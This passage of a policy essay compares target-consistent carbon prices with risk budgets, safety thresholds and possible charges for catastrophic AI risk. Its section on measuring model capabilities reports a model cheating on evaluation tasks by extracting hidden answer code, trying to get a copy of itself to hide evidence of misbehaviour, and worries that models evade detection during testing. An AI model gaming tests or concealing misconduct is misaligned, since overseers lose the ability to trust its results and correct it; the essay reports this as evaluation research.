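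The Commission also drew on national studies from the Deep Decarbonization Pathways Project, in which research teams modelled how their own countries could cut emissions deeply. These studies could include links between sectors that a roadmap misses. The Canadian team compared a carbon price alone with a package that added standards for vehicles, buildings and large emitters, and rules on methane and land use. The package halved the carbon price needed to bring emissions below 2 tonnes per person by 2050. But the team did not estimate the total cost of either policy, so its result does not show that the package was cheaper.

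Global models gave the widest range, from $15 to $360 a tonne in 2030 for a two-in-three chance of staying below 2 degrees. The Commission traced the highest price to a model that assumed very little substitution between technologies, and the lowest to one that assumed everyone foresees future prices perfectly.

### How judgement narrowed the range

The Commission did not use a formula to derive its figures from this evidence. It acknowledged that its range was narrower than a simple literature review would have produced, because its members had judged how relevant the more extreme calculations were.

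The Commission set the lower end at $40–50 mainly for efficiency. A government that relied on a very low price and many other policies might cut emissions too much in some sectors and too little in others. The Commission also thought that a substantial early price would send investors a clear signal. It said that the Paris goal was still achievable with lower near-term prices if governments took stronger action through other policies or charged more later, though the total cost might be higher.

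The Commission's members gave less weight to scenarios with prices above $80–100 because these generally assumed slow technical progress, unfavourable social and economic trends, or little help from other policies. Those assumptions may still prove correct. One scenario the Commission cited, from the International Energy Agency and the International Renewable Energy Agency, has prices of $120 in rich countries by 2030. The price needed could therefore exceed the top of the range, as the words "at least" in the Commission's conclusion allow.

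The range also rises slowly, by about 2.3 per cent a year between 2020 and 2030. On a Hotelling path with a 5 per cent discount rate, $40–80 would grow to roughly $65–130 over the same period. The Commission preferred to start relatively high because it thought a strong early price could avoid large increases later, although it might also impose higher adjustment costs at first.

### Differences between countries

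The Commission gave a range partly because the right price differs between countries. A single world price would be cheapest if rich countries could compensate poor ones without limit, but actual payments are small. An emissions cut that costs the same number of dollars in two countries therefore does more harm in the poorer one, where people have less to give up.

A given carbon price also tends to have a stronger effect in a poorer country. By the Commission's figures, a dollar buys 3.8 times as much in India as the market exchange rate implies, so a tax of $40 a tonne burdens an Indian household about as much as a tax of $150 would at American prices. Expensive borrowing weakens the effect of a carbon price. On balance, the Commission expected the appropriate price in some low-income countries to be below its range, and hoped that prices would converge as incomes did.

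The Commission's range therefore combines differences between countries with uncertainty about what any one country needs, so a finance minister in a middle-income country with strict building standards cannot tell from the range whether $50 is about right or far too low.

### When a single price is not best

Critics of the Commission objected that a government could meet the same goal more cheaply with one carbon price and no other measures. Stiglitz replied in *Addressing Climate Change through Price and Non-Price Interventions* (2019) that a single price is the best policy only under special conditions, chiefly that governments can freely compensate the people who lose from it and that markets otherwise work well. When these conditions don't hold, the best policy can involve different prices for different uses, as well as regulation and public investment.

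In a simple example of how this can happen, a government wants to cut emissions by 120 million tonnes. Rich people emit by flying and poor people by heating their homes. In each activity, every million tonnes cut adds $1 to the marginal abatement cost. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to a poor person as to a rich one. The table includes only the cost of cutting emissions, not the tax payments.

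| | One price | Two prices |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon price for flying | $60 | $80 |
| Carbon price for heating | $60 | $40 |
| Cost to the rich | $1.8 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Cost to the poor | $1.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Total cost | $3.6 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Total with the cost to the poor counted twice | $5.4 billion | $4.8 billion |

Two prices cost more money than a single price but do less harm to welfare. The government could do better by keeping the single price and transferring $1 billion from the rich to the poor. The poor would then bear $0.8 billion, as they do under two prices, and the rich would bear $2.8 billion instead of $3.2 billion. Two prices are worth their extra cost only if the government cannot make that transfer.

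The strength of the argument therefore depends on how well governments can compensate people. A carbon price raises money that can pay for compensation. The Commission cited evidence from twenty developing countries on fossil fuel subsidies, which act like a negative carbon price. If a government cuts $100 of these subsidies and shares the money equally among its people, the poorest fifth gain $13 on average and the richest fifth lose $23. But equal payments may not cover the losses of poor households that drive long distances or live in draughty homes. The case for different prices is stronger between countries, because transfers between them are much smaller relative to the need.

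Other market failures are a separate reason not to rely on a single price. Drivers hesitate to buy electric cars where there are few chargers, and companies hesitate to install chargers until more people drive electric cars. A very high carbon price might eventually overcome this problem, but if the government pays for the first chargers, a much lower price would probably be enough.

### Immense risks and several market failures

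Stern, Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor broadened the argument in *The Economics of Immense Risk, Urgent Action and Radical Change* (2022), which criticises the use of integrated assessment models (IAMs) to find the best level of warming. They start from the premises that climate change could cause immense losses and that it is only one of several market failures affecting the shift to clean energy.

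The Commission had already listed many of these failures. Companies that develop a new technology capture only part of its benefit, because others learn from it. Lenders struggle to assess unfamiliar projects. Burning coal and oil also pollutes the air, and the Commission cites an estimate that avoiding the resulting deaths is worth $50–380 per tonne of CO2 cut. The low end of that range equals the Commission's minimum carbon price for 2030.

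Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor argue that the standard models largely leave out both features. In these models, damage rises smoothly and stays moderate, and the economy works well apart from its effect on the climate. Cutting emissions therefore always means giving up some output today, so slow cuts are bound to come out as the best policy. If markets are already failing in other ways, some climate policies could make people better off even before counting the climate benefit. Stern, Stiglitz and Taylor propose that governments choose a temperature limit as a judgement about risk, then design a set of policies to meet it, including a carbon price.

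The two features do not support this conclusion equally. Suppose a new way of making steel costs $100 per tonne of CO2 saved. Each tonne saved avoids $60 of climate damage, and the experience lowers other steelmakers' costs by $50. The method is worth using because its benefits total $110, but a carbon price of $60 will not lead steelmakers to adopt it. A government that relies on the social cost of carbon (SCC) can solve this by keeping the $60 price and adding a $50 subsidy for the learning. Several market failures thus justify having several policies, but not replacing a damage estimate with a limit.

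The case for a limit has to come from the size of the risk. It resembles Weitzman's argument that expected damage depends on extreme outcomes about which there is little evidence. This is a good reason to distrust a precise SCC. But some of the same criticisms apply to the models that produce target-consistent prices, because these also represent learning and rapid technical change poorly. The Commission wrote that many attempts at formal modelling had "proved misleading". In response, it relied on its members' judgement, which outsiders cannot check.

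### The case for keeping the SCC

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues defended the SCC against proposals of this kind in 2021. They mainly objected that a price derived from a target doesn't show whether the target is worth meeting.

Suppose a target requires a price of $75 a tonne, and a regulation would save a million tonnes at a cost of $70 each. An appraisal using the target-consistent price shows a net benefit of $5 million. If each tonne does only $40 of damage, the regulation makes people $30 million worse off, but the appraisal doesn't show this loss. The opposite error is also possible. If each tonne does $190 of damage, a measure that costs $100 a tonne is well worth having but fails the appraisal.

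Stern and Stiglitz can answer that the SCC does not reliably provide this information either. The Commission reviewed the literature and concluded that many past estimates probably understate the harm "by very large margins", because they omit effects such as violent conflict, mass migration and irreversible changes to the climate. On this view, nearly 200 countries already judged whether the goal is worth its cost when they met in Paris and weighed the risks as best they could.

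This answer shows why a low SCC should not overrule a temperature limit, but it does not give governments another way to find out whether the limit is too strict or too loose. Their agreement on the limit is weak evidence that it is right, because two degrees was partly a convention and governments may have agreed to it without intending to pay for it.

Even an underestimate of damage can help test a target, because a target that passes against low damage would also pass against higher damage. The Environmental Protection Agency's lowest SCC for 2030 is $140 a tonne, and the Commission's price for that year is lower even after adjustment for inflation. That comparison is not enough to show that the Paris goal passes, because the Commission's price assumes that other policies also cut emissions, and the last tonne cut under those policies may cost far more. A fair test would compare the SCC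 with the full cost of the last tonne, which the Commission did not estimate.

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues are therefore right that a government needs a damage estimate, however rough, to examine its target. Their argument is less persuasive for a government that has already committed to a target and, like the UK in 2009, needs to choose measures to meet it.

When they wrote, the choice of method made little difference to the carbon value, because the US government's SCC of $51 for 2020 was within the Commission's range for that year. The Environmental Protection Agency later estimated the SCC for 2020 at $190, more than twice the top of that range.

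### Actual prices against the corridor

In 2017 governments put no price on 85 per cent of the world's emissions and priced about three-quarters of the rest at less than $10 a tonne. Coverage has since roughly doubled. The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) lists 87 carbon taxes and trading schemes, which cover nearly 30 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. The bank's announcement of the report, *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), gives the average price as almost $21 a tonne, about twice what it was ten years ago.

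The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2024* (2024) gives the Commission's range for 2030, adjusted for inflation, as $63–127. That is just over a quarter higher than the original range, roughly matching the rise in US prices since 2017. Today's average carbon price is a third of the new minimum. Carbon prices rose by 7 per cent in the past year, and at that rate the average would be about $28 in 2030 and would not reach $63 until the early 2040s.

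Few emissions carry a price as high as the Commission recommended. The World Bank's *57 carbon pricing initiatives now in place globally* (2019) reported that less than 5 per cent of priced emissions did in 2019, which was less than 1 per cent of all emissions. *Global carbon accounts 2025* (2025), from the French climate institute I4CE, put the share at 20 per cent of priced emissions. Carbon pricing covered 28 per cent of global emissions, so this was between 5 and 6 per cent of the total. I4CE used the Commission's original price range, so the share that meets the inflation-adjusted minimum may be lower.

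Governments also sometimes remove a carbon price. Carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent in 2025, largely because Canada ended its federal fuel charge that April, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. Such reversals can make investors doubt that other carbon prices will last. Those investors demand a higher return on clean projects, which raises the carbon price needed to make the projects competitive.

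This shortfall does not prove that the world will miss the Paris goal. A country can cut emissions through standards, subsidies and public investment without pricing carbon, and the Commission accepted that poor countries might reasonably set prices below its range. Taxes on motor fuel also discourage emissions, although carbon pricing statistics exclude them. Counting them would not have closed the gap in 2017, when 80 per cent of emissions from energy use faced a price below $40 even with fuel taxes included.

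The low prices show that carbon pricing is contributing less to emissions cuts than the Commission intended. Other policies would have to make up the difference, probably at a higher total cost. Prices don't show whether they are doing so, but emissions provide evidence that they are not, since Climate Action Tracker projects 2.7 degrees of warming under current policies.

The corridor is out of date even after adjusting for inflation. The Commission wanted governments to review prices regularly as they learned about emissions and technology. Since 2017 the world has emitted more than 350 billion tonnes of CO2, which shrinks the remaining carbon budget and raises the price needed to meet the goal, but solar power has also become much cheaper, which lowers it. The range of $63–127 reflects neither change, so a government that reached it by 2030 could still be charging too little.

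## Setting a limit on catastrophic risk from AI

A target-consistent carbon price starts from a limit on something scientists can measure, such as tonnes of CO2. To price catastrophic risk from AI in the same way, a government would first have to set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe, such as terrorists using an AI system to make a biological weapon or AI systems escaping human control. This limit could be a risk budget, a cap on the total probability of catastrophe accepted over a stated period.

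### The arithmetic of a risk budget

A risk budget limits the sum of the hazard rates, the yearly probabilities of catastrophe in Margolis and Nævdal's model. If the sum over a period is H, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is

1 − e^(−H).

Suppose a government accepts a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over 50 years. The cumulative hazard, H, can then be at most −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005, which allows an average hazard rate of about 0.0002 a year, or 1 in 5,000. H and the probability are almost equal for risks this small but diverge for larger ones. A hazard rate of 0.02 a year for 50 years gives an H of 1 but a probability of 63 per cent.

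Hazards from different sources also add up. If five developers each impose a hazard of 0.0002 a year, the chance of catastrophe over 50 years is nearly 5 per cent, although the risk from each one alone stays within 1 per cent.

The next table compares two ways of using the same 50-year budget.

| Hazard rate | First year | Probability over 50 years | Probability over 500 years | Probability over all time |
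|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.02% | 1% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Halves every 10 years | 0.07% | 1% | 1.03% | 1.03% |

A constant hazard, however small, eventually uses up any risk budget, just as constant emissions use up a carbon budget. The philosopher Toby Ord made this point in *The Precipice* (2020) about existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. He called for "a strict risk budget over our entire future", in a passage quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *What is existential security*. At a steady risk of 1 per cent a century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average. If the risk started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a 90.5 per cent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. Ord thought such a decline might not need ever greater effort, because better institutions reduce the risk in many centuries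 at once.

The hazard also has to fall fast enough to keep its total over time finite. If the risk is 1 per cent in the first century, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. A constant hazard is tolerable only if it is tiny and the future is finite. In the forum post's example, a risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

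A risk budget differs from a carbon budget because CO2 emitted decades ago still warms the world, whereas a hazard that did not lead to catastrophe has no lasting effect. After ten safe years, a government could reasonably argue that only future risk matters and start a new budget. But if it renewed a 1 per cent budget every ten years, it would accept a risk of nearly 5 per cent over 50 years. Later governments can keep to the original cap only if they count the risks that people have already survived.

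### Limits in nuclear power, aviation and industry

Regulators in other industries already use numerical limits on the probability of disaster. In nuclear power, these limits came decades after the first reactors. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk from an ordinary reactor until 1975. In 1986 the commission proposed that the chance of a large release of radioactive material should be below 1 in 1 million per reactor per year. In 1990 it endorsed a further benchmark of 1 in 10,000 for severe damage to the reactor core.

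These figures apply to each reactor. If 100 reactors each only just met them for 50 years, the chance of at least one case of core damage would be 39 per cent, and the chance of at least one large release would be 0.5 per cent.

The NRC uses the figures to judge whether its ordinary safety rules are strict enough, but does not enforce the figures directly. It decided in 1990 that risk calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements, and it later told its staff to state that safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

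*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits in several other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million.

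Between two such levels, many regulators require companies to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", a principle from British workplace safety law. The UK's Health and Safety Executive has interpreted this to mean that a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Bishop's clause allowed society to abandon a safe minimum standard if the cost was too high. Under these regulators' rules, a company cannot use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit, but below that limit cost determines how much further it has to reduce the risk.

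| Event | Annual probability | Probability over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage at a US reactor | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Large release from a US reactor | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| Death of a member of the public from a UK nuclear plant (unacceptable above) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |
| The same (broadly acceptable below) | 1 in 1 million | 0.005% |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year | 1 in 330,000 | 0.015% |
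| AI catastrophe under a 1% budget | 1 in 5,000 | 1% |

By these standards, an AI risk budget of 1 per cent over 50 years is loose. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, it would allow each person a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying each year, twice the level that UK regulators consider unacceptable for a nuclear plant. To match the broadly acceptable level, the budget would have to be 200 times smaller.

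Even that comparison treats the deaths as if they happened separately. Many regulators set a second limit for accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 billion a year. A government could therefore justify almost any AI limit by copying the limit from a suitable industry.

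A regulator could instead weigh the benefits of AI against the harm, which few regulators have done systematically for any technology. Maritime regulators used company revenue to measure how much benefit aviation produces for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances. Either way, choosing the limit requires a judgement about damage, as it did for the climate.

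### Proposed limits for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that governments and companies adopt risk thresholds for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. A risk threshold specifies a harm and a probability. For example, it might require that an AI system not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues leave both numbers open. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose them, but they want companies to start experimenting now. A company that releases a model already accepts some risk without saying how much. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

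In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a limit on risk as a budget that developers can "spend". For example, a developer that wants to improve its model's coding ability could allocate more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other risks. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the total through a democratic process, and that developers should publish their own limits until regulators do.

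They give numbers only as illustrations, such as a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, or a chance of less than 1 per cent a year of $500 million in economic damage. At a constant 10 per cent a year, an event is almost certain to happen within 50 years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance is 39 per cent. Limits at these levels might suit harms that society can recover from, but not an unrecoverable catastrophe.

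To apply the budget, Campos and colleagues pair a measure of how dangerous a model is with a measure of how good the safeguards are. In their fictional example, a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a cybersecurity test needs a specified level of protection against theft. If the developer cannot provide that protection, it has to stop development until it can.

A limit also needs a definition of which risk counts towards it. Many developers assess marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to a baseline such as an earlier model or a competitor's. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, warn that total risk can then rise unnoticed. Suppose a rule lets each new model add 0.00005 a year to the hazard from the one before. After 20 models that each add this much, the hazard has risen by 0.001 a year, five times what the 1 per cent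 budget allows, although every release followed the rule. A risk budget avoids this only if it covers all models and all developers together.

### Capability thresholds and the EU code

Most developers' safety frameworks use capability thresholds rather than probability limits. These thresholds are levels of AI ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical ones present "a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that quotes these definitions, scored OpenAI's framework at 0 per cent for expressing risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework gives no probability for any specific risk.

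OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three new models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but not in AI self-improvement. It says the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. Without a limit on probability, an outsider cannot check whether the safeguards are sufficient.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) have to specify criteria for when a large-scale risk from a model is acceptable, and use them to decide whether to develop or release the model. The criteria are normally tiers based on the model's capabilities, and a company may add estimates of risk. Each company sets its own tiers, and the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so two companies could comply while accepting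 very different chances of one.

The same capability can pose very different levels of risk, depending on how many groups try to misuse it and on the safeguards in place. The table shows this for a hypothetical model that gives any group using it to build a biological weapon a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, when the group would otherwise have had none.

| Situation | Groups that try each year | Share that get past safeguards | Expected attacks a year |
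|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards | 100 | 1% | 0.0001 |
| Strong safeguards, more groups | 1,000 | 1% | 0.001 |
| Stolen model without safeguards | 100 | 100% | 0.01 |

The model is equally capable in all three rows, but only in the first is the risk within the 0.0002 a year that the 1 per cent budget allows. A capability threshold can also be too strict, because a dangerous ability does little harm if no one who would misuse it has access to it.

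Koessler and colleagues suggest deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. In the first row, a hazard of 0.0002 a year corresponds to a model that gives each group a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, so the developer would set its capability threshold at that level. The developer could then test the model's capabilities without estimating the full risk each time. But someone still has to estimate how many groups would try and how many would get past the safeguards, and revise the threshold when those numbers change.

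### Estimating the probability of catastrophe

Expert estimates differ too much to establish whether the world is within a 1 per cent budget. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, gave a median of 0.38 per cent. Spread evenly over the period, these imply hazard rates of about 0.0004 a year, twice what the budget allows, and 0.00005 a year, a quarter of what it allows. Ord's estimate in *The Precipice*, a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, implies a rate about five times what the budget allows. All these estimates predate today's AI systems.

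Quantitative models break the problem into parts. *Dark Speculation* (2025) uses a simple model from insurance in which disasters occur at random at some average rate, and the size of each loss follows a probability distribution. Suppose the average loss is $1 billion. If losses follow an exponential distribution, about 1 disaster in 22,000 costs more than $10 billion. With a fat-tailed distribution that has the same average, the figure could be 1 in 400. As in Weitzman's work on the climate, the estimate depends on the most extreme outcomes, for which there is hardly any data. The model also covers only the types of disaster that its builders have thought of.

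Another approach is to estimate the probability of each step towards a disaster and multiply the results. For a biological attack, the steps might be having the idea, acquiring the material, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving each step to a different assessor, because a company that has to stay under a limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. This makes it harder to manipulate the total, but the errors still multiply if every assessor is too optimistic. If all five estimate half the true probability, the product is 32 times too low.

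A good safety record could not confirm that the risk is within the limit either. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a constant hazard rate is below 0.0002 a year, the world would have to go about 15,000 years without a catastrophe. Nuclear regulators have the same problem, since confirming a rate of 1 in 1 million per reactor-year would take about 3 million reactor-years. Engineers instead calculate the risk from failures of a plant's parts, many of which are common enough to have been recorded. Even so, the NRC's advisory committee warned in 1987 of a "fundamental inability" to calculate precise values of risk. For AI there are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

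### Measuring what a model can do

Capabilities are easier to measure than probabilities, but even those measurements are becoming unreliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes on 50% of attempts, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

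The result depended on how METR treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, the latter being more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust, and they are far less precise than estimates of fossil CO2 emissions.

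Besides the cheating, the tests included too few long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more, so the tests could not reliably measure longer time horizons. METR still concluded, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Rough evidence can be enough to judge that a model is well below a capability threshold, but a risk budget also requires a numerical estimate of the remaining risk.

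Models may also behave differently when people test them. OpenAI told METR about incidents that included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, but warned that later models showing much less of it might have learned to avoid detection. A regulator could then mistake a more dangerous model for a safer one. Carbon accounting avoids this problem because the amount of CO2 released by burning a tonne of coal does not depend on whether anyone measures it.

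The evaluation also depended on the company's cooperation. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. METR therefore cautioned the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. To enforce a risk budget, a government would need its own right of access.

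In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now proposes to look beyond a model's capabilities and analyse incidents inside AI companies, whether a company's AI agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more AI. This evidence could help a regulator see whether the danger is growing, but it would not by itself show whether the hazard rate is 0.0002 or 0.002 a year.

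## Deriving a price from an AI risk limit

Suppose a government limits the hazard from AI to 0.0002 a year, the average rate that a 1 per cent budget over 50 years allows. The government could turn this limit into a price, as with a carbon budget, if it knew each developer's costs of reducing risk. Nobody knows these costs, so the following example uses invented ones.

### Two developers under one limit

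Developers A and B each create a hazard of 0.001 a year if they spend nothing on safety. Spending reduces the hazard exponentially:

h = 0.001 × e^(−x/s),

where x is yearly safety spending and s is the amount that cuts the hazard by 63 per cent. For A, s is $1 billion. For B, it is $3 billion.

The marginal cost of reducing the hazard is s/h, which rises as the hazard falls. Total spending is lowest when this cost is the same for both developers, as it was for Baumol and Oates's factories. B's hazard must therefore be three times A's, so A's is 0.00005 and B's is 0.00015. The marginal cost for each developer is then $2 billion per 0.01 percentage points of yearly risk. This is the shadow price of the limit, and a government could charge it to developers.

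| Rule | A's hazard | B's hazard | Total hazard | Yearly safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of $2 billion per 0.01 points | 0.00005 | 0.00015 | 0.0002 | $8.7 billion |
| Equal limits for A and B | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | $9.2 billion |
| Same charge, but safety costs twice as much | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | $11.8 billion |

In this example the price is the sum of the two values of s divided by the limit, which comes to $4 billion. Halving the limit doubles the price. If the government underestimates the cost of safety by half, as in the third row, the total hazard is twice the limit and the chance of catastrophe over 50 years is about 2 per cent instead of 1.

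### What the limit implies about damage

The damage-based price of 0.01 percentage points of risk is 0.0001 times the loss from a catastrophe, so it equals $2 billion only if that loss is $20 trillion. A government that chose this limit, knowing these costs, would in effect value the loss at $20 trillion.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), offers a way to check that figure. It uses $10 million per life, a standard value in US safety policy. At that value, $20 trillion corresponds to 2 million deaths. The deaths of all 340 million or so Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, which would make the damage-based price $340 billion, 170 times the target-consistent price.

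A gap this large suggests the limit is far too loose if it is meant to prevent extinction. At a charge of $340 billion, A and B would reduce their combined hazard to about 1 in 850,000 a year, and their safety spending would rise only to $29 billion. If the catastrophe would instead kill 200,000 people, the damage-based price would be $0.2 billion, and the limit would be too strict.

This conclusion depends just as much on the cost of safety. In his baseline case, Jones assumes that AI poses a one-time 1 per cent risk of extinction after ten years. He also assumes that half of this risk cannot be removed at any price, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. For the United States, the first cuts in risk would then cost about $830 billion per 0.01 percentage points. That is more than 400 times the price in the example and well above the $340 billion of damage that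 each such cut would avoid, so the limit would be too strict even if the harm were extinction. No price could meet it anyway, because the half of the risk that cannot be removed averages 0.0005 a year over the ten years.

Jones's inputs for this baseline do not support his conclusion that the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. The spending would cost about $46 trillion at today's GDP. It would cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $11 trillion at $10 million per life. In the March 2025 draft, Jones appears to measure the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, which makes the value of life about ten times too high relative to the spending.

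With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case saves lives worth about 40 cents, so the best level of spending is zero. At a risk of 5 per cent, the low end of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar saves lives worth about $2. In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls $100 billion of spending "straightforward to justify". That is plausible if the risk is several times his baseline, if safety spending is more effective than he assumes, or if the calculation includes future generations.

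### Weighing the risk against growth

The example leaves out the benefits of AI because A and B can buy safety without slowing down. If the only way to reduce the risk is to delay AI or do without it, the cost of safety includes the growth that people give up. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated the largest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting if AI raised growth in consumption from 2 to 10 per cent a year. The answer depends mainly on η, which in the Ramsey formula measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer.

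| η | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

If η is 2 or 3, the welfare people get from consumption has an upper limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because fewer deaths from disease directly offset the chance of dying in a catastrophe. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, and their view would lower the acceptable risk.

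A 1 per cent risk budget is below every figure in the table, but this does not make it the right limit. The figures show only when AI is better than no AI, not whether another $2 billion of safety spending would be worthwhile.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a much stricter result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Using an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, they find that AI is worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent, even if AI raises growth to 30 per cent a year. A damage-based approach can therefore support very different limits.

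### What a government could charge for

A government cannot measure a hazard the way it measures fuel use, so it would probably have to charge for something easier to observe. Jones ends his 2025 paper by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and spend the revenue on safety research. In "Plan A", a 2026 scenario by Larsen and colleagues, countries would cap their total production of computing power and robots, auction tradable permits and share the revenue among their citizens, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) discusses taxing companies on the number of calculations they run or the tokens (small units of text) they sell to users, though its focus is efficiency rather than catastrophe.

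Computing power is the easiest of these to observe, but it tracks risk poorly. Suppose A and B use the same amount. A tax that raised $4 billion would charge them $2 billion each, although B's hazard is three times A's. If A spent another $1 billion on safeguards, its hazard would fall by 63 per cent, but its tax bill would not fall and might rise, because safety research uses the same chips. A government could exempt safety research, but the economist Li Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that such research is hard to distinguish from research on capabilities and may itself advance them.

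A tax on computing power could also increase the total risk by slowing development. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), separates state hazard, the monthly danger of having a model in use, from step hazard, the danger of each advance to a stronger model. Suppose state hazard is 0.01 a month and the advances add 0.1 in total. If development takes 18 months, the cumulative hazard is 0.28 and the chance of catastrophe is 24 per cent. If the tax doubles the time to 36 months, the chance rises to 37 per cent, unless developers use the extra time to make their models safer.

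A charge on each model could rise with its capabilities, but would not reflect how good its safeguards are. A charge on deployment, such as a tax on tokens, would fall mostly on harmless uses and would not cover models that companies use only internally. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic expects the opportunity for high-stakes sabotage by AI to arise first in systems that AI companies use extensively themselves.

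Compulsory liability insurance would track risk more closely, because insurers would have a reason to charge dangerous developers more. But they would price only the losses they might have to pay. If a policy covers up to $100 billion and the annual hazard of a $20 trillion catastrophe is 0.0002, a fair premium is $20 million a year, while the expected loss is $4 billion a year.

A tax on computing power is easier to defend as a source of revenue than as a price on risk. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax can pay for regulation even if it does not make companies bear the social cost of what they do. To set the rate, a government would then need a budget for the regulator rather than an estimate of the risk.

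### Where the carbon analogy fails

Carbon pricing relies on the tonne as a common unit, but AI risk has no agreed equivalent. A regulator could instead use independent assessors' estimates of hazard. If the assessors estimated every developer's hazard at half its true level, the charge in the example would still divide safety spending efficiently, but the total hazard would be twice the limit. If they underestimated only B's hazard, the total would still exceed the limit, and the spending would also be divided inefficiently.

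The cost curve is also unknown. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard. In his scenario, developers have to halve the hazard of the most advanced model almost six times to meet a monthly limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, so the work takes about 17 months. If the research is half as productive, the work takes 34 months, longer than the 30 months Gan allows for development before a rival might overtake them.

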